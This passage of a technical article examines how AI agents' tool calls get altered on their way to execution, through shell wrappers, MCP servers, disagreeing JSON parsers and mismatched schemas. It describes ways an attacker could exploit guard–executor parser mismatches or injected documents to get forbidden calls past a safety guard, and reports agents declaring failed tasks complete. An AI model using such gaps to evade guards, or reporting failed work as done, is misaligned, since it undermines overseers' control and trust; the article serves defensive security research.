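Li and colleagues also told the models about the added shell. Six of the eight configurations then recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points on that path, but their rewritten commands scored 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than the originals when run directly. The correct text for a command therefore depends on the path it takes. Without information about that path, a guard can't predict from the text alone what a command will do. A standard command checker flagged only about a third of the commands that the added shell broke.

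Structured tools can also change legitimate values, even though their arguments travel as JSON with no shell in between. Yang and colleagues sent 20 awkward but legitimate values, with quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks and the like, to 22 MCP servers, and ten servers changed at least one value. Most of the 22 execute commands, but four only pass JSON values to their own backend, and one of these four changed a value on each operating system.

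The paper's text describes odd behaviour in three of the four servers, perhaps because some of it lies outside the 20 test values. A server that fetches web pages replaced backslashes in addresses with forward slashes. A database server described a table that doesn't exist when the table's name needed quoting, and a file server on Windows put content somewhere other than the file named in the call. All three reported success, and no tool description mentioned the change. Four servers are too few to estimate a rate, but these cases show that JSON protects an argument only until the server's own code handles it. Omitting optional fields during translation can also change a structured call, but the study did not cover this.

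### A commit message without its quotation marks

Suppose a developer at the travel company renames a field and asks an agent to record the change in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. The agent writes:

```
git commit -m 'Rename "notify" to "confirm"'
```

This is correct PowerShell. The single quotation marks delimit the message, and the double ones are part of it. The harness then appends the command to a line that starts a new PowerShell process. When that process splits its command line, it treats the double quotation marks as delimiters and removes them. The remaining script, `git commit -m 'Rename notify to confirm'`, is also valid, so Git stores the message without its quotation marks and reports success. A guard that read the agent's text would have approved a different message from the one Git stored.

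Even if the wrapper stopped stripping the inner quotation marks, they would still be lost. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version in the study, does not escape them when it passes the message to Git, so Git's start-up code treats them as delimiters and removes them. Nobody can observe this second fault until the wrapper is fixed.

Yang and colleagues ran 13 models three times each on a task of this kind, using a launch with both faults. Every model wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs stored the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent declared the task complete although it had failed.

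A change that causes an error can mislead the agent in another way. In a second task, the same 13 models correctly quoted a file name containing a special character, but the launch removed the quotation marks. PowerShell then reported an error about the special character, and the models began revising a command that had been right.

### Who gets the blame

In the company's sessions, 426 calls failed with a parse error from Bash or Python. Based on the witnesses and parsers, the path caused 306 of these failures, faulty text from the model caused 84, and the other 36 arose in another interpreter that the command started. The agents recovered from 162 of the path failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and did not retry the other 114.

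Developers who want to know why an agent failed increasingly ask a language model to read the trajectory, the record of the agent's calls and their results. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) presents three such judges for systems in which several agents cooperate. One reads the whole log at once. Another reads it step by step and stops at the first mistake. The third decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

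Yang and colleagues tested these judges on 102 failures from the company's sessions, using only cases where two human annotators agreed on the label. The path had caused 56 of them. The judge that read whole trajectories attributed 97 of the 102 to the model and none to the path. The step-by-step judge correctly attributed 29 of the 56 path failures, but it also attributed 20 of the 46 others to the path, so it did little better than guessing. The method with witnesses identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

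The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because they were designed to identify an agent and a step, so Yang and colleagues had to count any verdict that named a tool as blaming the path. The judging model, Qwen2.5-72B, was also far from the best available in 2026, and a stronger one might detect clues such as an error on a line beyond the end of the command. But a trajectory contains only the call as the model wrote it and the result that came back, so even an excellent judge may have no evidence of a silent change.

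The researchers drew the sample separately from each verdict of their own method, so 56 of 102 is not an estimate of how often the path is at fault. The 306 of 426 figure is closer to a real rate, but only for parse errors at one company.

People can also blame the wrong component. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), an analysis of bug reports, found that users often ask for safeguards in the harness, while developers may attribute the same problem to the model.

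This matters to evaluators, who often convert transcripts from different agent frameworks into one format to compare the agents. The converted transcript contains the call the model wrote, and readers naturally assume that call is the one that ran. The conversion may also drop the details of how each harness launched its commands, which were the best hint that a different call could have run. Logs that store only the call the model wrote also don't show what ran.

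Translation can shift benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues built IEC-Bench from the kinds of change they had observed, and it includes 135 questions that take several dependent calls to answer. With direct JSON calls, one model answered 29 more of these questions than another. With one PowerShell launch, it answered two fewer, so someone who saw only those scores would have picked the other model. After a repair of that launch, it led by five. The repair restored only a small part of the original lead, so having to write shell commands instead of JSON probably lowered the stronger model's score more than the altered calls did.

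Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish, along with the score, the format the model had to answer in and the path its commands took. Yang and colleagues would also keep the launch the same when comparing models.

In IEC-Bench tasks designed to trigger a change, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A safety evaluator reading the transcripts might count these reports as dishonest, although at least some of the agents had received a success message. Likewise, a model that appears to have run a destructive command may have written a harmless one. Before judging a model's character from such a case, an evaluator would need to know what the program received.

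### Repairing the call or refusing it

Adding more quotation marks and escapes often moves the problem to the next parser. When Yang and colleagues requoted every argument, they restored the original call for only three of the 30 injected faults that had changed one. Their repair tool, INTACT, instead sends the call through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For instance, it can put the command in a file for the shell to read, or encode it so the wrapper has no quotation marks to remove. If the route has no such channel, INTACT writes each argument by the rules of the program that will parse it. If two hops are faulty, it prepares the text for the later hop and then wraps the result for the earlier one.

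INTACT refuses a call that it can't deliver as written, and reports to the agent what it didn't execute and why. One Windows shell ends a command at the first line break, so INTACT refused all 54 multi-line calls on that launch. A refusal uses up one of the agent's attempts, but running part of a script could do something nobody asked for.

The team tested the repair on pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, where the agent had passed the harmless version and failed the one that triggers a change in translation. It then replayed the agent's recorded actions with only the faulty hops repaired. Of 173 such failures that contained a changed call, 137 (79.2%) became passes. None of 187 comparable failures without a changed call did, which is good evidence that the repair affects only the path. In 22 of the 36 unrecovered cases, an action that no hop had changed caused the failure. In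 another 12, the agent had already given up after a misleading error, and the remaining two used a construct that INTACT doesn't support.

The launch from the commit example shows why the order of hops matters. Of the launch's 69 recoverable failures, repairing the process interface alone recovered none, repairing the wrapper alone recovered 31, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who fixed the wrapper and tested again would have found 38 failures that the wrapper had masked.

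When the researchers showed the models both the sent and the received version of a call, the results did not improve significantly. In the company's sessions, by contrast, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including 227 that would otherwise have changed. None of the rerouted calls that ran changed, and the median delay was 4 milliseconds.

Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem in its own product. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a version, first seen on December 3, in which Pro and Max subscribers' long Bash commands on Windows are either delivered in full or refused. The entry doesn't mention merged backslashes, which caused the silent changes.

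The same version gives administrators a setting that keeps each command in a single argument for tools that match command lines, though long commands may then fail. A delivery method that preserves a command for the executor can thus make the command harder for other software to inspect. Yang and colleagues similarly say that when a repair rewrites a call, the harness's permission rules must still be applied to the original. The approval is then only as reliable as the repair, because the rules are never applied to the text that the shell receives.

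Fixing a shared component at its source can cause new problems. According to the GitHub bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*, PowerShell's attempt to fix a "longstanding problem" with quotation marks and empty arguments broke some calls to cmd, an older Windows shell.

### Accidents and attacks

A guard that reads the emitted call correctly will still be wrong about any call that changes later, and the Windows sessions contain 1,199 such calls without any attacker. The error matters only if it lets a forbidden action through, and a commit message that loses its quotation marks violates no plausible policy. Yang and colleagues did not check the changed calls against a policy, so nobody knows how many would have violated one.

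The rates don't apply to attacks either. They depend on what developers and their agents usually write, whereas an attacker who can influence a call will look for text that a hop changes in a useful way. A hop that alters one ordinary call in a hundred may alter every call of a particular form, and the attacker needs only that form. An attack is still harder to cause than an accident. Many of the observed changes only break a command, but an attacker needs one that turns a permitted action into a specific forbidden one, and must also get the model to write the text that triggers it.

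For the same reason, a long record without accidents is limited evidence of security. The 161,214 Linux calls arrived intact because the harness passed the command to Bash without reprocessing it, and this is a better reason for confidence than the number of calls. But the witnesses observed only the executor's side, so a guard could still have misread the calls.

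## Why do correct parsers read the same call differently?

The guard and the executor can disagree about an intact call even if neither parser has a bug. The standard for a data format defines which texts are valid but may not define what all of them mean, so each parser's developer has to choose an interpretation.

Let *R*(*b*) be the set of results that the standard allows for an input *b*. A parser is correct if its result belongs to *R*(*b*). A correct guard and a correct executor must agree if *R*(*b*) has only one member, but if it has more, their results *g*(*b*) and *e*(*b*) can differ.

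Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, divide the work of turning bytes into a call into six steps and identify an open choice at each:

| Step | What a component has to decide |
|---|---|
| Frame | Where the call ends, and what to do if the text stops early |
| Decode | Which characters an escape or an unusual symbol stands for |
| Build | Which copy of a repeated name counts, and which names are the same |
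| Type | Whether a number in quotation marks is a number, and how to store a very large one |
| Validate | Which fields the schema admits, and whether to fill in missing ones |
| Bind | Which call an approval or a result belongs to |

An analyst at the security company Bishop Fox suspects that the specification left some of these choices open because a strict rule would have broken some of the popular JSON parsers that already existed.

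### Names that repeat or differ only in capitals

CouchDB's two parsers could return different values for a repeated name because the JSON standard only recommends that names within an object be unique. In the current version, Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259, 2017), names "SHOULD be unique", and Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when one is repeated. Many parsers return only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair.

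Each way of handling a repeated name has its uses. A parser that fills a table one pair at a time overwrites the earlier value without any extra code, and people who write settings files often expect a later line to override an earlier one. Keeping the first value suits a program that searches for one field and stops when it finds it. An editor needs every pair so that its user can see the mistake. Reporting an error is the safest choice for a guard, but the parser must then store every name it has read, and it will reject data that other programs accept.

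It isn't clear whether a parser may reject text with repeated names. Bray's standard requires a parser to accept every text that fits the grammar, and the grammar permits repeated names. But Bray also mentions parsers that report an error for repeated names, and doesn't call them wrong. A parallel standard, TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, explicitly lets a program impose its own restrictions on meaning. Bray's *The I-JSON Message Format* (2015), a stricter profile, forbids repeated names and compares names only after decoding any escapes. This removes the ambiguity only between programs that both enforce the profile.

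Programmers also have to decide whether `notify` and `Notify` are the same field. Most JSON parsers treat them as different. The original JSON package of Go, a programming language common in server software, ignores case when it fills in a structure that the programmer has declared. This is convenient because Go requires the names of those fields to start with a capital letter, while JSON names usually start with a lowercase one. But when a call contains both spellings, a parser that ignores case can treat them as one repeated name, while another parser treats them as two separate fields.

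In March 2016, a Go user reported the behaviour to the developers (cyberphone, *encoding/json*), and a participant in the discussion called it "quite diabolical for security". The maintainers of go-jose, a security library, made *Safe JSON*, a modified copy of Go's package that matches the capitalization of names exactly and rejects repeated names, so that go-jose agrees with its counterparts in other languages.

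Go's developers couldn't change the original JSON package because the project promises that existing programs will keep working. The package's documentation lists several behaviours that may cause trouble between systems but "cannot be changed". *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (Tsai, Martí and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a second package, which took five years to develop. By default, it matches upper and lower case exactly and rejects repeated names.

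Go made the new package a standard part of the language in August (Go, 2026). The old package keeps its behaviour and will never be removed, according to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*. Two official parsers for the same language can therefore give different results for the same text. The guide describes a tool that runs both packages on live data and reports every difference. An operator could similarly compare a guard's parser with an executor's.

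### Large numbers and numbers in quotation marks

Bray's standard lets each parser limit the size and precision of numbers. JavaScript and many other systems store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which has 53 binary digits of precision and represents every integer up to 2⁵³ exactly. Just above 2⁵³, it can represent only even integers, so 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. Bray considers integers safe to exchange only between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1, which is about nine quadrillion. A 17-digit customer number lies outside this range, and a parser may turn it into another customer's number without reporting an error.

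The floating-point format is fast, uses a fixed amount of memory and handles fractions, which is enough for most programs. Some languages instead store integers of any length exactly, which makes arithmetic slower. Other parsers reject any number they can't represent, which avoids losing digits but also blocks some legitimate calls.

Many parsers can't represent 64-bit integers exactly, so programmers often put large numbers in quotation marks to make parsers treat them as text. Bray's I-JSON profile recommends this, and Go's newer JSON package has an option for it.

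The receiver then has to decide whether a field that expects a number should accept text. Converting the text to a number works for senders who follow the recommendation and for models that add quotation marks by mistake. Rejecting the text prevents identifiers such as reservation 00417 from losing their leading zeros.

Suppose a guard limits a group booking to nine seats and receives the number of seats as text, which the executor later converts to a number. A guard that compares the values as text could approve twelve seats, because "12" comes before "9" in alphabetical order. A stricter guard would reject any text value because the rule concerns a number, but it would also block calls within the limit that the executor would have handled correctly.

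### Calls that arrive broken, incomplete or out of order

A language model writes a call piece by piece, and the result may not be valid JSON unless the provider constrains the output. The model may omit a closing bracket, leave a stray comma or put a sentence before the JSON. A framework can report the error and ask the model to try again, but this takes time and money and may produce the same mistake. The framework can also repair the text itself. Most repairs are obvious, and developers who judge a framework by how many tasks its agents complete will prefer one that makes them.

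Bray's standard allows a parser to accept forms that aren't JSON, while TC39's advises against it. A repair is a guess about what the model meant. If a bracket is missing after a passenger's details, the next field could belong to the passenger or to the whole reservation, and two repair programs may place the bracket differently. As with Squid's repairs, the check is safe only if the executor receives the same repaired version as the guard.

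Incomplete calls also occur in normal operation, because many providers send the arguments in pieces while the model is still writing. To show progress, a user interface can use a parser that temporarily closes any open brackets and reads what has arrived. That parser is unsuitable for deciding whether a call may run, because if the stream stops in the middle of a refund of 250 dollars, the parser may return 25, which is also a plausible amount.

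Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut argument texts at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside a number, one parser returned the shortened number as if it were complete, another component passed the unfinished text on as a string, and the strict parsers rejected it. They also found a streaming parser that could combine two copies of an argument into a value that neither copy contained. They tested these parsers separately, not as a guard and an executor working together. They recommend checking streamed arguments only after the last piece has arrived.

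Even complete calls can be matched to the wrong results. A model may request several calls at once, and the results may come back in a different order. Matching results to calls by position is simple and works if every component keeps the order. Matching by ID works in any order, but requires a rule for an ID that is missing or appears twice.

To test this, the team built a response containing one permitted and one forbidden call, plus five variants in which IDs or results were faulty or out of order. The guard approved calls by position, while the executor looked them up by ID under one of three common rules. The forbidden call ran in 10 of 18 runs, even though the guard and executor parsed the arguments identically. The researchers wrote the guard and the lookup rules themselves, so the count doesn't show how many products are affected. A wrong match can also mislead the model by giving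 it one call's result as the answer to another.

### One word, several spellings

JSON lets a program write almost any character either directly or as an escape, a sequence that starts with a backslash and gives the character's number. A call can therefore contain the word café as `café` or `caf\u00e9`. Some programs escape every character outside the basic English set so that older software can handle the text. Every correct JSON parser turns both versions into the same word.

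Suppose a company plans to open a café and wants a guard to stop emails that mention it. A raw-text filter, which searches the call without decoding it, finds "café" when it is written directly but misses it when a letter is escaped. Adding the escaped version to the list of forbidden words would help only a little, because a sender can escape any of the four letters and write the hexadecimal digits in uppercase or lowercase. The filter should decode the text first and then search for the one word. Bray's standard likewise notes that, when comparing names, programs agree on which strings are equal if they convert the escapes first.

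A guard that decodes repeatedly until no escapes remain, as a precaution, can misread a call. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to save a note on how to write é in JSON. The note contains a backslash, a `u` and four hexadecimal digits. JSON represents that backslash as two backslashes, and decoding once restores the note. Decoding a second time turns the escape sequence into the letter é, so the guard would check a different note from the one the executor saves.

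A filter should decode a call as many times as the executor will. This is usually once, but if an argument contains JSON text that the tool parses again, the filter has to decode that argument twice. The filter can also search the intermediate versions for the forbidden word, which will cause some false alarms, but it should treat only the version that the executor will use as the call.

Even after a parser decodes escapes, the same text can be spelled in more than one way. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent é as a single character, which it supports for compatibility with older systems, or as a plain e followed by a separate accent, which works for accents on any letter. The two look the same on screen, but a JSON parser treats them as different strings because it compares the characters' numbers.

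Unicode therefore defines normalization forms, which are rules for converting such variants into a uniform spelling. NFC uses single characters where they exist, and NFD separates letters from accents. NFKC and NFKD also replace some characters with simpler ones that Unicode defines as compatible. This can help someone who types an ordinary 2 into a search engine find a raised one, but it can also change the meaning of text, because 10² becomes 102.

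Even the milder forms can erase a distinction that matters to an executor. Some file systems allow two files named café in the same folder, one with each spelling, while others treat the two spellings as one name. If a guard normalizes names, it can't distinguish the two files, but if it doesn't, it may miss a protected file under its other spelling. Neither rule is right for every executor, so the guard needs to use the same rule as the file system that will receive the call.

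Normalization also leaves some look-alike characters distinct. For example, none of the four Unicode normalization forms merges the Cyrillic letter а with the Latin a, and a person approving a call can easily mistake one for the other. Merging them in general would damage ordinary Russian text. A guard could instead restrict tool and field names to a small alphabet and flag values that mix alphabets. It should pass those values on unchanged, because replacing suspicious letters in the call could redirect it to a different file or customer.

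Parsers also differ in how they handle bytes that don't form valid characters. Go's older JSON package replaces them with a standard symbol, which keeps the program running but can make two different strings identical. The newer package reports an error. The Go project describes the replacement as a form of data corruption because it changes what the string means.

Escapes cause trouble in ordinary systems too. The official Go library for Model Context Protocol no longer escapes certain characters by default, because the escapes had made some servers fail. Go adds these escapes to make JSON safe to embed in web pages, and a correct JSON parser removes them. The failing servers presumably handled part of the text without decoding it.

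### Twelve parsers side by side

To find out how often such choices conflict, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical bytes to 12 parser configurations and five schema validators. These included parsers from programming languages, agent frameworks and MCP libraries. A wrapper around each ran its real code and returned either the resulting call or a rejection. A separate program compared the results without parsing anything itself. They call the result a disagreement if two parsers accept an input but return different calls, and a split if only one accepts it. They identify four components only by letters because private reports about them are still open.

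| Kind of input | Distinct inputs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | Used as controls | No disagreement in any pair |
| Repeated or disguised names | 22 | 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed on at least one |
| Large numbers and other types | 24 | Two official MCP SDKs split on 21 of the 22 that either accepted |
| Escapes | 3 | All parsers agreed |

One of the 12 configurations served only to isolate a particular behaviour. The other 11 are deployed parsers, which form 55 pairs. The 43 disagreements arise because parsers differ in which copy of a repeated name they keep or in which names they treat as the same.

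The proportion of pairs that disagree depends on which parsers the researchers chose. Three of the 11 are configurations of the same Python library, one of which keeps the first copy of a repeated name only because a programmer can set it up that way. Another parser is an outdated version with a flaw that its developers have since fixed. Without the first-copy configuration and the outdated version, the paper's results imply that 24 of the remaining 36 pairs disagree, all over capital letters. The remaining nine parsers all keep the last copy of a repeated name, but no rule requires this, and a guard that keeps the first would disagree with all of them.

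Programming language poorly predicted whether parsers agreed. Two parsers written in Go disagreed, while the two official MCP SDKs gave the same result for all 22 altered names.

Those two SDKs disagreed on types in 21 tests. One converted a number in quotation marks and accepted integers beyond 2⁵³, while the other rejected both. Twenty of the disagreements came from tests of integers too large for 64 bits, and one came from the number in quotation marks, so the total reflects two differences in design. Another component accepted the large integers but lost their last digits.

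A split is usually less dangerous than a disagreement, because the call stops if either the guard or the executor rejects it. In a disagreement, both accept the call, so there is no warning. A call can still run after a split if the guard lets through whatever it can't parse, as most of the firewalls in *WAFFLED* did.

All the parsers decoded the escapes identically, so the mismatch in that case is between the parsers and filters that read the raw text. Switching to another correct JSON parser wouldn't fix it, and the filter has to work on decoded text instead.

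The 43 of 55 figure comes from deliberately awkward inputs. The parsers agreed on ordinary inputs, although the validators and a component that fills in default values could still produce different results. The test indicates that someone who can choose the bytes will often find a difference they can exploit. In the same study, an attacker who could rewrite calls in transit got an executor to perform actions that the guard had not approved.

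Strict parsing removed the disagreements over names. Go's newer package rejected all 22 altered inputs when the researchers also set it to refuse unknown fields. It ignores them by default, so an operator has to change that setting.

### Two fixes to the MCP Go SDK

The official Go library for MCP is a public example of how a correction can introduce a new disagreement. The library originally used Go's older JSON package, which ignores capitalization in field names, while JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP builds on, defines exact names. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) warned in February that a policy layer looking for the exact names might miss a message that the library would accept. The flaw, CVE-2026-27896, affected every version before 1.3.1. The old parser also treated two unusual Unicode characters as ordinary letters.

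The developers replaced the parser with one from another project, which distinguished capital from lowercase letters correctly but ignored a null Unicode character at the end of a name. It could therefore read two names that other programs treated as different as the same name, and the later value would replace the earlier one. GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026) described this second flaw, GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj, three weeks after the first. The other project fixed its parser, and version 1.4.1 of the MCP library included the fix.

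Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both flaws. The advisory database rates the first 7.0 out of 10 for severity and the second, which was in the replacement, 8.2. Every release before 1.4.1 had at least one of them.

Choosing a parser that matched names exactly was still sensible, because the specification requires exact matching. The mistake was easy to miss because the new parser did fix the reported problem. A test that compared MCP libraries in several languages on the same unusual names, repeated whenever a library changed its parser, would have been more likely to expose both flaws.

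### What models copy into a call

An attacker who plants text in a web page needs the model to copy it into a call, but the model may correct, decode or leave out the feature that makes two parsers disagree.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this with six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four open-weight models. Each model read a document that asked it to copy certain values byte for byte, and then had to call a second tool. The document contained one escaped value and 11 forms that would alter the structure of a call, such as a repeated name. A unique tag on each let the researchers track what arrived. They ran 25 trials per model.

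None of the 11 forms survived in the structure of a call in any of the 250 trials. The evidence on repeated names is narrower because the researchers could see the raw text from only three of the models. For the other seven, a provider or router had already parsed or rewritten the call, which could have removed a repeated name before the researchers saw it. The three models whose raw text was visible wrote no repeated names in 75 trials, or in 120 more that explicitly asked for both copies.

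There were no cases in 195 trials, so by a standard rule of thumb the true rate is below about 1.5%, provided that the trials are independent and typical. The trials used only a few phrasings, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But a guard behind one of the other seven services also benefits if the service removes repeated names, whatever the model wrote.

Escapes in ordinary arguments also proved harmless. Several models copied the escaped value, but the copies the researchers could inspect contained either the decoded word or a literal backslash followed by the rest of the sequence. In both cases, a raw-text filter and a parser find the same thing. In another test, the models had to create a file whose name an attacker had disguised with an escape. Of 120 trials, 100 produced a call with some version of the name, and none created the forbidden file.

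Copying unusual text is a different behavior from obeying an injected instruction. The team gave the four open models two versions of a document, one with an instruction to change an argument and one with the escaped value. Qwen3.8-27B never followed the instruction in 25 trials, but copied the value in 19. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction every time and never copied the value. A developer who tests only whether a model resists injected instructions will therefore miss cases where it copies unusual text.

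The protection largely disappears when a tool takes JSON text as an argument. A tool might, for example, accept a whole settings file as one string and parse it later. To the model, the contents of the string are text to reproduce, and reproducing it accurately is normally what the user wants. When the researchers asked for an exact copy, the models preserved these forms in most calls:

| Form inside the string | Copied verbatim |
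|---|---|
| Repeated name | 81 of 86 calls |
| Name with an added invisible character | 65 of 78 |
| Name with different capitals | 82 of 84 |
| Escaped file name | 72 of 84 |
| Unusual numbers, or numbers in quotation marks | 279 of 280 |

The totals differ because some requests produced no call. When the researchers later ran the copied strings through pairs of parsers, many strings produced two different readings. The parsers were real, but the researchers had written the surrounding tools. An attack of this kind also needs a guard and an executor that read the same call differently.

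Tools that take JSON text in a string seem uncommon. A survey of 106 public MCP servers found 24 tools, on six servers, with descriptions that call for it. A guard could parse that text before checking it, but it would first have to identify which arguments contain JSON, and none of the 24 schemas marked those arguments.

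## What is lost when components hold different schemas for one tool?

A guard and an executor can parse a call identically and still end up with different calls, because each may then apply its own schema. The schema determines which fields are valid, and some components use it to add values that the model never wrote. One tool often has several schemas at once. The tool server publishes one, a framework rewrites it for the model's provider, and the guard may hold a copy that somebody approved months ago.

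### What a schema leaves open

JSON Schema is a language for describing JSON data, and a validator is a program that checks data against such a description. The `cancel_reservation` schema shown earlier requires `reservation_id` and makes `notify` optional, so a call without `notify` is valid.

A call with an extra field called `reason` would also be valid, because JSON Schema accepts whatever a schema doesn't forbid. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, the schema `{"type": "object"}` accepts an object with any properties. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` forbids unlisted fields, but only in the object where it appears, so every nested object needs its own.

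A schema can also declare a default value for a field. The `default` keyword is only an annotation, so the standard doesn't require a validator to insert the value. Some components fill in defaults and others don't, and the standard allows both.

Some tools accept alternative sets of arguments. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a bank's transfer tool that handles both internal and wire transfers. Its schema uses `oneOf`, which requires a call to match exactly one of the two argument sets, so a call can't mix them. A translator that replaces `oneOf` with `anyOf`, which requires at least one match, may let a mixed call through.

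A schema's meaning also depends on the version of the schema language. In draft-07, an older version that many programs still use, the `items` keyword can hold a list of schemas, one for each position in an array. The newer 2020-12 version doesn't allow this. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave validators a schema with such a list, the draft-07 validators accepted the schema and rejected the test arguments, while the 2020-12 validators rejected the schema itself.

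In that case, every validator at least reported an error. But a difference can also go unnoticed, because validators normally ignore keywords they don't know. Caldeira closes the transfer schema to undeclared fields with `unevaluatedProperties`, which, unlike `additionalProperties`, takes into account the fields declared inside the alternatives. Draft-07 has no such keyword, so a draft-07 validator can accept undeclared fields that a newer validator rejects.

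A schema can name its version in a field called `$schema`. If it doesn't, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification sets the version to 2020-12. Model Context Protocol's proposal for this rule requires servers to name any other version they use, and clients to validate against the version that applies. The rule no longer helps once a translator passes the schema to a component that doesn't know it came from MCP.

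### A missing field and its default

Suppose the travel company gives `notify` a default, so that customers normally receive a confirmation:

```json
"notify": {"type": "boolean", "default": true}
```

The model then calls the tool with only the reservation number:

```json
{"reservation_id": "00417"}
```

A guard that fills in defaults works with a different call:

```json
{"reservation_id": "00417", "notify": true}
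```

The tool server doesn't fill in defaults, and its code treats a missing true-or-false value as false. If the company's policy requires a confirmation for every cancellation, the guard approves the call, but the customer receives no email. If the server filled in defaults and the guard didn't, the guard might deny a call that would have sent the email. The consequences are minor here, but a default can also decide whether a tool deletes files or only lists them.

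OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains the model's output to the schema, adds a third version of this call. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* requires every field to be present and suggests imitating an optional field by allowing null. The model may then write `"notify": null`. A component that fills in defaults normally keeps the null because the field is present, but the server's original schema rejects it because null is neither true nor false. The framework that rewrote the schema must therefore also rewrite the call, for instance by removing the null. The field is then missing again, and the guard and the server may again assume different values for it.

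Models often omit optional fields even when no attacker is involved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 40 calls from each of six commercial models for a tool with an optional field that had a default. Five of the models omitted the field in all 40 calls. The sixth, gpt-5.4-mini, omitted a different optional field in 31 of 40. Omitting a field makes sense when the usual value will do. These calls cover too few tools to give a general rate. In OpenAI's strict mode, every call included all the fields, so filling in defaults made no difference.

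Anthropic's strict mode allows incomplete calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the arguments match the schema, but the schema may contain optional fields, and the sample response for a weather tool omits the optional temperature unit. A developer who moves an agent from OpenAI to Anthropic with strict mode on could therefore start receiving incomplete calls. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* suggests making a field required if it has a reasonable default, and having the model write the value explicitly. This advice is meant to keep schemas simple enough to process, but following it also removes the ambiguity about defaults.

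### What 5,778 deployed tools declare

To find out how common these ambiguities are, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers. The servers were the 100 most used in Smithery, a public registry, and six official reference servers. They read only the published schemas and did not run the servers' code.

| Property of the schema | Share of tools | Share of servers with such a tool |
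|---|---|---|
| Top level is open to undeclared fields | 100% | 100% |
| Version of JSON Schema is missing | 99.8% | 97.2% |
| At least one field has a default | 10.7% | 60.4% |
| Contains alternatives, combinations or references | 2.0% | 23.6% |

The researchers then checked the 4,693 distinct schemas with two widely used validators, each in its draft-07 and 2020-12 versions. They also compared a call that omitted every field with a default to the same call with the defaults filled in. For 558 schemas (11.9%), on 64 servers, components could end up with different arguments or different verdicts. Only 17 of these cases arose because the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. Defaults caused the other 541, so a consistent rule about defaults would remove nearly all the differences that this test could detect.

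The 11.9% is a share of schemas, not of calls. Many servers probably apply the declared default in their own code, and for those servers a guard that fills in defaults checks the same call that the server runs. Other defaults may have little effect on safety. The survey doesn't show how many of the 541 schemas have a default that would change a guard's decision.

The result for undeclared fields is surprisingly uniform for servers written by so many developers. The paper describes the schemas "as the registry serves" them, so the registry may have removed some restrictions that the servers declared. Even when a tool accepts an undeclared field, it may never use it, because the official MCP libraries drop such fields before the tool's code runs. These fields cause trouble mainly when a layer in between forwards every field it receives.

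### What providers accept and translators change

The July 2026 version of MCP allows the full 2020-12 language for a tool's arguments, as long as the arguments form an object. Model providers accept less, especially in strict mode:

| Feature | OpenAI, strict mode | Anthropic, strict mode | Gemini | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | Only imitated with null | Up to 24 per request | Allowed | Allowed |
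| Undeclared fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Older schema format can't forbid them | Schema may forbid them |
| Alternatives | `anyOf`, but not at the top level | `anyOf` and, with limits, `allOf` | `oneOf` refused in tests | All forms in 2020-12 |

In those tests, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent a schema with `oneOf` to Gemini and to OpenAI's strict mode, 80 times each, and both rejected every request. OpenAI's default mode accepted the schema, but outside strict mode the model's output isn't guaranteed to match it. Anthropic warns that without strict mode a model may return the string `"2"` instead of the number `2`, or omit a required field.

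Google Cloud describes two fields for supplying a schema to Gemini: `Parameters`, which is based on the OpenAPI format for web interfaces, and `ParametersJsonSchema`. The older OpenAPI-based format doesn't recognize the name `additionalProperties`. The documentation of LangChain for the Elixir programming language warns that including it makes the whole request fail, and that the error message doesn't name the tool responsible.

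Translators drop unsupported features, rewrite them or reject the schema. LangChain's translator drops the keywords that Gemini rejects. This keeps the agent working, but a schema that forbade undeclared fields now allows them. A guard that takes its schema from the translated request instead of the tool server loses the restriction too. *Tool schema mapping*, the notes for another Gemini adapter, explains that the adapter uses the older format for compatibility. The adapter therefore can't pass on references to other parts of a schema.

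Rewriting a schema can turn a rule into advice. Suppose a schema for group bookings limits the number of seats to nine. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support numerical limits, so most of the company's SDK helpers for structured outputs remove the limit and mention it in the field's description. Some helpers then check the response against the original schema, but others don't. Pydantic's agent framework uses Anthropic's conversion in strict mode. A Pydantic test file shows that the framework also removes `$schema` in every mode, so the translated copy no longer includes the JSON Schema version the author used.

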